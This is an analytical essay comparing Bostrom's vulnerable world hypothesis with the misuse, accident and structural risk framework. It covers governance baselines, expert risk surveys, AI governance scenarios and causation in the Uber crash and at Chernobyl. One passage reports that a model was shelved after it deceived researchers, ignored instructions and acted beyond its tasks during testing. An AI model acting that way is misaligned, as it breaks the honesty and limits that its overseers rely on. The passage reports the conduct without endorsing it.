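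### When people misunderstand each other

Structural risk also includes dangers that arise because people cannot tell what others intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology increases misunderstanding or makes defensive actions look like aggressive ones. Missile silos had this effect during the Cold War. According to Bostrom, a country could build hardened silos to retaliate after an attack, but enough of them might also let it strike first.

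Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is planning an attack, and then sees the rival building missiles. A rival that planned to attack would build them 90% of the time, and a purely defensive rival 30% of the time, because they are also useful for defence. The government should now raise its estimate to about 14%. In the earlier example, a first strike became worthwhile at 10%, so the government might now attack a rival that is probably defensive.

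Bostrom's scheme can cover part of this, because he allows that a country might attack, wrongly believing it would survive. But his definition of Type-2a mentions only abilities and incentives. Someone who relied on it might overlook measures such as hotlines and inspections, which can make war less likely by correcting mistaken beliefs, even if neither side's aims change.

Many other structural harms are too small, or of the wrong kind, to be Type-2 vulnerabilities. A monopoly that AI helped to create could raise its prices without endangering civilization. People might lose most of their privacy by accepting one convenient service after another, each collecting a little more data. This resembles Type-2b because many people make small choices with a large combined effect, but the effect is not devastation. Bostrom thinks convenience might gradually lead to something close to total surveillance,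 which he suggests could protect civilization from Type-1 vulnerabilities.

Kilian treats incentives as only one of three forces behind structural risk, along with trust and power. He classifies structural risks by their origin. Some have "antecedent structural causes", which exist before the AI system causes harm. For example, competition may push a company to release a model it has not tested properly, or a tradition of sharing software openly may give hostile states access to it. Others have "antecedent AI system causes", as when recommendation algorithms push social media users towards more extreme material, or when AI makes nuclear forces easier to find.

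Kilian's third category is "deleterious feedback loops". For example, American distrust of China contributed to restrictions on selling it advanced computer chips. The restrictions led to a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own, which could worsen the rivalry. The simple launch game leaves out such loops because its payoffs never change.

The classification is useful for tracing how a danger grows, but its boundaries are loose. One of Kilian's examples of an AI system cause is the use of AI to design a biological weapon, so even deliberate misuse can count as structural. He admits that deciding which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. His categories also do not separate few actors from many, although he notes whether each force acts on individuals, organisations, states or the whole world.

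### How much does competition constrain AI companies?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence that AI companies are not in the prisoner's dilemma above, in which none of them would hold back an unsafe model. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

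The decision is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, though not with the simple dilemma. In their model, teams usually take some precautions, but fewer than would be best for everyone. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by waiting. Gangwar notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to cancel, because customers are unlikely to want a model that deceives them or uses their software without permission.

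A long pause would be a much harder test. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. If they meant it, they may have thought that they could slow down together but that slowing down alone would do them too much harm.

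Faster progress could put a company that pauses at a greater disadvantage. If AI tools doubled the speed of research at every leading company, one that paused for three months would fall behind by what used to be six months of progress. If only one company had sped up, it could catch up more quickly after a pause, so pausing might set it back less.

Such an acceleration could happen without competition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a firm with no rivals keeps improving its technology until the added risk outweighs the added profit. A single AI developer might therefore also use AI to speed up its research, and competition accounts only for the risk that companies take beyond what they would take without rivals.

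Companies in a race may also want to hide how fast they are progressing. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to this secrecy, since teams that know more about one another's capabilities may take greater risks. But secrecy could also make it harder for rivals to see whether a company has slowed down, which they would need to know before they could safely stop together.

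## What governance does each classification take for granted?

Risks in both schemes depend partly on governance. A race between AI companies is less dangerous if someone can make all of them slow down. A pathogen that many people could make would be much less dangerous if the police reliably caught everyone who tried, and a careless developer can do less harm where an inspector can shut it down.

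Anyone who calls something a risk assumes a governance baseline, meaning certain laws, institutions and enforcement. Bostrom included his baseline, the semi-anarchic default condition, in the definition of his hypothesis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not define one for the triad, so readers have to infer it from the remedies the two discuss.

### Which remedy fits which vulnerability?

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, making policing extremely effective, and establishing effective global governance. He expects little from changing motives. He would slow some dangerous lines of research, but he thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently.

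That leaves policing and global governance, which he calls today's two "governance gaps". To close the policing gap, a state would need an extremely reliable way to stop any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, even if no punishment would deter them. To close the global governance gap, the world would need a reliable way to solve the most serious coordination problems between states, even when a state has strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it.

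Preventive policing is the main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities, and a rough calculation shows how effective it might have to be. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is willing to attack, and that each of them can make the weapon and try once. If each successful attack killed a million people and police stopped 90% of the attempts, the remaining 800 would kill 800 million people, which is still below Bostrom's threshold. If a single success could devastate civilization, stopping 99.9% would leave about eight successful attacks. Stopping 99.99% would still leave a 55% chance of at least one success, and stopping 99.999% would leave a chance of about 8%.

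Type-1 vulnerabilities can also require global governance, because one country's failure could endanger everyone. Suppose ten million people can make a pathogen and one in a million is willing to use it, so there are about ten would-be attackers. If every country stopped 99.9% of attempts, the chance of a successful attack would be about 1%. If a country with a tenth of these people stopped none, the chance would rise to about 64%. Bostrom says other states would have grounds to complain about such a country, even if it refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy. He sees a mild version of the problem in biology today, where the United States vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but there is no global coordination, so someone with bad intentions could look for a country with laxer rules.

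Type-2a vulnerabilities call for global governance. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then inspect for compliance, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. Better domestic policing would do little to restrain governments. Bostrom thinks it might even make things worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people. But better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify.

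Type-2b vulnerabilities usually need fairly ordinary enforcement and an agreement between states. Emissions, for example, take time to build up, so a government can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape punishment. Getting enough states to adopt the rules is harder.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | Does not address the cause | Does not address the cause, but could stop reckless actors from rushing ahead |
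| Type-1 | The main remedy | Needed if some states might not police their own people |
| Type-2a | Little help, and possibly harmful | The main remedy |
| Type-2b | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Needed to make every state do its part |

Neither remedy prevents Type-0 disasters, because even a well-governed world could trust a mistaken safety calculation. More caution could help, but Bostrom warns that one careful actor achieves little if many incautious ones soon get the same technology. Global governance could restrain the others while the careful actor ran more tests. He adds in a note that leaders with powerful surveillance might be either more or less prone to the foolish decisions that cause these disasters.

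Type-0 therefore sits a little awkwardly in Bostrom's hypothesis, which says that devastation is extremely likely "unless" civilization sufficiently leaves the semi-anarchic default condition.

### The price of extremely effective policing

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuses. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could misuse the system.

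Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He says the price may soon fall to that level, and thinks the system could then pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Bostrom doubts that a government would have time to build a reliable surveillance system after a specific danger appears. Building one would take years, but a laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass murder. Bostrom therefore raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

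He acknowledges serious objections to this. Surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its way of life on everyone else. People who thought everything they said was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. Even if one government left the system unused, the next would be tempted to use it, and it would be hard to dismantle. If a harmful ideology or interest group took over a world government, there might be no other society left to show that a better way of life was possible.

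Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Bostrom replies that a system could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it, and could show officials only the information they needed. He also argues that a well-designed project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. But his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He claims that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that this reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true.

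The comparison is harder than that probability alone suggests. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a Type-1 vulnerability, and a surveillance system would prevent three-quarters of the resulting disasters, reducing the chance of devastation by 15 percentage points. If the system also created a 5% chance of a permanent world dictatorship, many people would still be right to hesitate, because civilization might recover from the death of 15% of humanity but could not recover from a permanent dictatorship.

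Bostrom also suggests starting with smaller measures that involve far less surveillance. Governments could track key biological materials and equipment, make suppliers check who their customers are, and screen staff in certain laboratories. He warns that these measures would cover only some dangers and might work only for a while.

### Does the triad assume that someone can enforce the rules?

A critic could argue that the triad takes good government for granted. Some of the evidence comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who associate misuse and accidents with remedies, such as access limits and punishment, that mostly fail if nobody can enforce them. For example, a journal might review sensitive AI research before publishing it, but as Bostrom points out about science in general, a frustrated author can go to a journal with lower standards or put the paper on a personal website. Punishment deters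 only people who expect to be caught and would mind being punished.

Better engineering still needs some enforcement if safety is expensive. A conscientious company may invest in safety anyway, but a rival that does not could charge less.

However, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed these remedies to argue that they were too narrow. They doubted that regulators could do the job, and they knew that no authority could impose rules on states.

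Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argued that new norms and institutions for AI would require the parties to share roughly the same definition of the problem and agree where to draw the lines. The parties would also need the technical means to detect violations and enough political power to punish them credibly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that an agreement could fail even under these conditions, but they took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. Like Bostrom, they wanted people to begin this work while the world was relatively calm.

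The criticism is therefore fair for the misuse and accident categories, at least as analysts commonly used them in 2019, but wrong about structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural category largely because they did not think existing institutions were controlling the pressures on AI developers and governments.

Assumptions about governance mainly affect the remedies for misuse and accidents, not how the two are defined. An AI-assisted attack is still misuse if nobody can punish the attacker. Bostrom's definitions, by contrast, include a baseline level of governance. Whether a pathogen creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how well states can stop people from making and releasing it.

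### What experts expect under two baselines

Some researchers now state their baselines openly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do over five years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

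The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average estimated chance of catastrophe for five of the 24.

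| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five remained above 10%, though all 24 were still at 5% or more. (The chances cannot simply be added together, because one catastrophe could involve several of the risks.)

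The baseline also changes which risks look most urgent. Competition drops by more than half, while concentration of power drops by about two-fifths. With pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm and inequality are among the five risks that stay above 10%, so both rank above competition. This partly supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's belief that institutions can reduce structural risks, but it also suggests that some are much harder to reduce than others. One expert pointed out that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

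These figures call for caution. The researchers described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined anything from a few safety standards to strict international rules. Risks that start higher also have more room to fall. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and may be more worried than other experts. The study's threshold was one million deaths, while civilizational devastation in Bostrom's sense would take about 1,200 times as many. Forecasting tournaments that asked about 800 million deaths by 2030 produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35%.

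Another difficulty is that one of the 24 risks, "governance failure", also affects all the others. It means that regulation and oversight do not keep up with AI, and experts gave it roughly a 14% chance of leading to catastrophe under business as usual. A scenario in which governments make sensible efforts already excludes part of this risk.

The experts gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers warn that both groups could fail together, because competition discourages developers from being cautious and tempts them to press governments for weaker rules. An analyst who counts on regulators to correct developers' mistakes may therefore be relying on people the developers can influence.

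### Four ways the world might govern AI

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher compare four possible baselines instead of two. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

In their "Light-Touch" scenario, which they thought resembled the world in May 2025, private companies develop AI with little government intervention. In a "US National Project", the American government takes charge of development and races to gain control over AI worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back one another's progress by threatening to damage dangerous AI projects. Their preferred scenario is "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them, perhaps for decades.

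They rate four dangers under each scenario.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments and depend on the strong assumption that loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI soon. Someone who rejected this assumption would probably rate the other scenarios more favourably.

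The risk of misuse is high only under Light-Touch, where Barnett and Scher expect companies to release highly capable models openly and criminals or terrorists to use them. A national project could keep such models away from terrorists, but it would also lead to an arms race and give a government dangerous power over everyone else. In Bostrom's terms, the project might prevent a Type-1 vulnerability while making a Type-2a vulnerability more likely.

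Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, global governance could come from one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. The ratings for the US National Project are a good reason to consider also how a state would become that superpower, since the attempt could cause war and success could lead to lock-in.

Threat of Sabotage would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to monitor and interfere with them. Even the preferred scenario carries a medium risk of lock-in. Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, but hope that careful design and shared enforcement would reduce this danger.

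### Relying on existing institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make much more optimistic assumptions in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, in that it may transform society but people can remain in control of it without drastic policies. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because businesses have to change how they work before they can use a new invention well. This would give regulators time to respond.

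For accidents, they think market forces will often give companies enough reason to be careful, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. They argue that competition has often led companies to neglect safety, as among American meatpackers and steamboat operators, and that this stops once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was the most careful of four large companies and had the best safety record, while Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

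They admit that social media went differently. People can usually tell when a fault caused a car crash, but researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. It is hard to make a company pay for harm that nobody can trace to it, and regulators were also slow to act.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training models to refuse harmful requests will do much to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, cannot tell whether it will be used for marketing or phishing. They would rather strengthen the defences that attackers face later, such as email filters and the checks that suppliers make before selling materials that could be used in biological weapons. They call this approach "resilience", which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it cannot foresee.

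They reject "nonproliferation", the attempt to limit how many people have powerful AI. They expect that governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce such limits as AI became cheaper. If many products relied on a few models, one flaw could also affect them all. Bostrom likewise expects that a dangerous enough technology would require harsh enforcement, but he takes this as a reason to consider surveillance. The disagreement depends largely on whether affordable defences exist. If society can cheaply stop a weapon from doing unacceptable damage, Bostrom agrees that the vulnerability is gone. If it cannot, defences such as better email filters would offer little protection.

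The essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs separate analysis. The omission is large when comparing the essay with Bostrom, because his main example of Type-2a is governments competing over weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no similar race between countries over civilian AI, because a country with lax rules would suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race. The argument works for a badly designed hospital system, but less well for an AI agent that attacks computers abroad or an accident that releases a contagious virus.

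They also distrust the kind of numbers the Delphi study collected. They argue that AI catastrophes have no useful record of similar past events and no precise model, so the estimates are only personal judgments. This criticism is fair for the exact percentages but less damaging to the comparison between scenarios, because the same people answered both questions. Even so, we don't know what kind of better governance the respondents imagined.

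In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They describe institutions as an important source of stability, but say that these need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They also want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. Their baseline is therefore partly a plan and partly a forecast, because it includes reforms that governments and other organisations have yet to make.

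### Which baseline fits late 2026?

American policy no longer fits the Light-Touch scenario very well. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

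Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. Noema takes the episode as a sign that AI is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it.

That seems right about the quality of the rules, but the government had enough power to remove two of the world's most capable models from the market in less than a day. It could do so because Anthropic controlled the computers the models ran on and had to obey American law. It could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded, or given the same order to a company in China.

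Power of this kind is also a poor substitute for predictable regulation, because a company that does not know what the government will object to cannot easily design its products to comply. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details of the AI testing framework. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge whether the tests are good or whether the government treats companies equally.

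Bostrom's baseline still fits relations between countries. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

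Disclosure and independent checks would help with the monitoring that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought an agreement would need. Governments would still have to agree on the limits and find a credible way to punish a state that breaks them. The compact is still a proposal, so an analyst should not count on its protection when estimating the risk of a race between states.

Governance in late 2026 is therefore best described as uneven. The United States can act quickly against an American company that runs its own models, though under unclear rules. Governments have much less control over models that anyone can download, and no one can reliably make the most powerful states cooperate. The institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay relies on are most useful for accidents and misuse involving a known company in a country with working courts. They offer the least protection against military competition,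 which the essay sets aside.

### When the baseline changes the category

Better governance can change the size of a risk, its kind, or both. In the example of the pathogen that ten million people could make, the chance of a successful attack was about 1% if every country stopped 99.9% of attempts. Without any policing, a successful attack would be close to certain. If one release could devastate civilization, Bostrom would see a Type-1 vulnerability in the unpoliced world, but would say that good enough policing had stabilized it. Under the triad, any attack would be misuse with or without policing.

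The category that the triad assigns to an AI race can also change. If companies launch unsafe systems early only because they expect their rivals to, the risk is structural. That risk is also a Type-2a vulnerability if the result could be devastating.

Now suppose a regulator can detect early launches and punish them heavily enough to make waiting the better choice. All the companies wait except one, whose reckless chief executive ignores the law, and its system causes a disaster that nobody wanted. A more careful chief executive would have prevented it, so the case now looks like an ordinary accident. Bostrom's Type-2a no longer fits well either, because the incentives favoured waiting. If the regulator had instead missed the flaw and approved the launch, the disaster would be closer to Type-0, even though the system and its flaw are the same in every version.

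## How far back should the cause of a catastrophe be traced?

A disaster's proximate causes are the last steps before the harm, such as a driver failing to brake. Its distal causes are the earlier conditions that made those steps possible or more likely, such as a company's failure to check on its drivers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look for distal causes as well as proximate ones. But every distal cause has causes of its own, so an analyst needs a reason to stop tracing them at a particular point.

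### Harms that no single change would have prevented

Courts in English-speaking countries usually begin with the but-for test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, a judge asks whether the victim would still have suffered the harm if the defendant had not acted. If so, the defendant usually did not cause it.

On its own, the test picks out far too many causes. A house fire would not have happened without a dropped cigarette, but it also would not have happened without oxygen, or if the smoker's parents had never met.

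The test also misses some causes. Suppose two arsonists light separate fires, each big enough to destroy a house, and both fires reach it at the same moment. The house would have burned down even if one of the arsonists had done nothing, so the test implies that neither of them destroyed it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Courts ignore the test in such cases and hold both arsonists liable.

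Something similar can happen in an AI race. Suppose one company launches an unsafe system on Monday and it causes a catastrophe, but a rival was going to launch an equally unsafe system on Friday. The world would have suffered a catastrophe that week even if the first company had not launched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law treats the event that produced the harm first as the cause. Only the first company would be liable for the harm, even if the rival was just as reckless.

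This affects how to read the triad's test for structural risk, which is close to asking the but-for question about each agent in turn. Even if the harm would have happened without any given agent, one or more of them may still have caused it. A company that caused harm has a poor defence in saying that somebody else would have done the same, though that may be a good argument for regulating the whole industry.

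The law is more lenient towards people who fail to act than towards people who act. Suppose a mechanic neglects to repair a car's brakes and the driver never presses the pedal. Either failure alone would have been enough for a crash, and courts mostly hold neither person liable in such cases. Many distal causes are failures to act, such as a regulator not inspecting a factory. Tracing a disaster further back can therefore lead from people a court would punish to people it probably would not.

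### Why the law stops where it does

The best-known account of where lawyers stop tracing causes is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, explains that they thought legal judgments about causes rest on ordinary ones. People divide the factors that were necessary for a harm into causes and mere background. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, identifies Hart and Honoré's two main principles as abnormality and choice, and argues that psychology experiments support both.

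People blame a fire on the cigarette and not the oxygen because a burning cigarette on a sofa is abnormal, while oxygen is nearly always present. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, an oxygen leak might well be the cause of a fire.

The law often traces a harm back no further than a deliberate act, because the person chose to do it. If someone carelessly leaves a gun on a table and a murderer picks it up, the murderer's decision usually breaks the chain of causation between the owner's carelessness and the death. A negligent act would not normally break the chain, and neither would an act done in response to threats. An extraordinary coincidence can also break it, for example if a freak storm kills an assault victim on the way to hospital.

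These principles fit misuse well, because an attacker who builds a weapon with an AI model makes a deliberate choice late in the chain of causes. They give less support to people who blame competition. An executive who launches an unsafe product for fear of losing customers has still made a choice, and commercial pressure is much weaker than the threats that would excuse someone in court.

The philosopher James Woodward's theory may be more useful to someone who wants to prevent the next disaster. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argued that one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention does not affect the second by some other route. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up will not prevent the storm, so the barometer is not a cause of it. The theory also counts each of the two arsonists as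 a cause, because if we imagine that one stayed at home, the outcome depends on the other's fire.

Woodward's theory allows a cause to be traced back past a deliberate choice, or any other point, as long as an earlier change would have altered the outcome. But a remedy aimed at an earlier cause can fail at more steps. Suppose a government requires cameras that watch drivers. This prevents a crash only if the company complies, a supervisor looks at the recordings, the driver then pays attention, and an attentive driver can stop in time. If each step has an 80% chance of working, the rule prevents the crash 41% of the time. Speaking to the driver directly skips the first two steps and works 64% of the time. However, if a hundred drivers would otherwise have similar crashes, the rule prevents about 41 of them, while speaking to one driver prevents at most one.

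### Is weak governance a cause or just a lack of prevention?

In *Man, the State and War* (1959), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared explanations of war that start from human nature, the internal politics of states, or the system in which states coexist. An efficient cause, such as one government's ambition or another's fear, brings a war about. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, is always present and is a permissive cause. Wars occur because there is "nothing to prevent them", as Waltz puts it in a passage quoted in an E-International Relations essay.

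Europe was as anarchic in 1913 as in 1914, so anarchy cannot explain why war broke out when it did. Waltz accepted that anarchy alone could not explain why any country would mobilise first. The E-International Relations essay examines whether anarchy causes war or only makes it easier, and argues that Waltz scrutinised this explanation less strictly than the other two because he favoured it. On Woodward's theory, anarchy is a cause if a world government would have reduced the number of wars. Hart and Honoré's principles would instead treat it as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire.

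Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition is partly a permissive cause. Its first two features, limited policing and limited global governance, are permissive because stronger policing or governance might have stopped a disaster. But the third, the wide range of human motives, accounts for the people and governments who would do the damage. A dangerous new technology is also permissive, since "easy nukes" would allow an angry person to destroy a city but would not cause the anger.

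How well the comparison works depends on the type of vulnerability. In Type-1, weak policing only permits the attack, since a nihilist would want to destroy a city even in a police state. In Type-2a, weak global governance also helps create the motive, because a government may want to strike first only out of fear of an attack that nobody else would prevent. Type-2b is in between. People want cheap fuel under any system of government, but without an agreement each country has less reason to give it up. In Type-0, better governance might not have prevented the disaster, so its absence is not much of a cause.

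A permissive cause is a better guide to the long run than to what will happen this year. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is about 40%, even though nobody can predict which year. Bostrom's hypothesis is about the long run, so it does not require identifying the attacker.

### What caused the Uber crash?

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Eleven months later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the real problem arose earlier. In their account, the car detected the woman early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was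 reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes two separate braking systems. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted one, but Uber disabled it during self-driving tests because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from two systems. Uber's own software could brake, but its engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

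The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the hardest braking that Uber allowed to prevent the crash. Volvo's system might have done better. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, it avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her walk across the road and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

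Zwetsloot and Dafoe's early account was too simple about the brakes, but it may still be right about the pressure on the engineers. A car that brakes violently for no reason endangers the traffic behind it and can embarrass its engineers in front of a new boss, so both concerns could have led to the same decision.

The investigators also found a more immediate cause, which the 2019 article does not mention. The person Uber employed to sit in the driver's seat and take over if necessary was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the three minutes before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

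There were good reasons to look beyond the driver. People are very bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and she had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Another driver might have put the phone away, but Uber had done little to ensure that its drivers did.

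The probable cause did little to determine who received the NTSB's recommendations. Of the six, two went to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state officials and one to Uber. None was addressed to drivers. In the criminal case, by contrast, a prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

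### Two explanations of Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, during a test of a turbine generator, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine surged out of control and was destroyed. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts attributed the disaster to an improbable series of rule violations by the plant's staff. An advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this explanation plausible and based a report on it, known as INSAG-1.

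Soviet officials admitted to some design flaws. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, they and INSAG-1 maintained that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned these flaws into a disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* quotes an IAEA safety analyst who said just before the meeting that the accident "certainly was human error".

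The advisory group revised its judgment six years later in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, giving much more weight to the reactor's design. When cooling water in this type of reactor turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up, which produced more heat and more steam. Operators could slow the reaction by lowering rods that absorbed neutrons, but each rod had a length of graphite attached below it. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the reaction there. Shutting down the reactor could therefore make things worse for a moment, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

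The group thought this flaw had probably been decisive, though it could not be certain. Engineers had discovered it in 1983 at a plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants and said he would correct the design, but he did not. The Soviet experts left the flaw out of their account in Vienna, and the group acknowledged that INSAG-1 would have been different if they had included it.

Some of the supposed violations also turned out to have been within the rules. Nobody had forbidden the staff to run the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. The IAEA's advisers still thought the operators had shown very poor judgment by changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping, when they couldn't reach the planned power level.

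A Soviet commission came close to applying Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Its 1991 report, which the advisers reprinted, cited psychological research that found Chernobyl's staff were no better or worse than staff at other Soviet nuclear plants. A different crew with the same reactor, instructions and training might therefore have made similar mistakes.

The two explanations led to different remedies. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years in prison. This punishment left the rods in other reactors unchanged. According to information the advisers received, Soviet engineers also redesigned the rods, cut the time to insert them to 12 seconds, and gave every reactor of this type an additional fast shutdown system.

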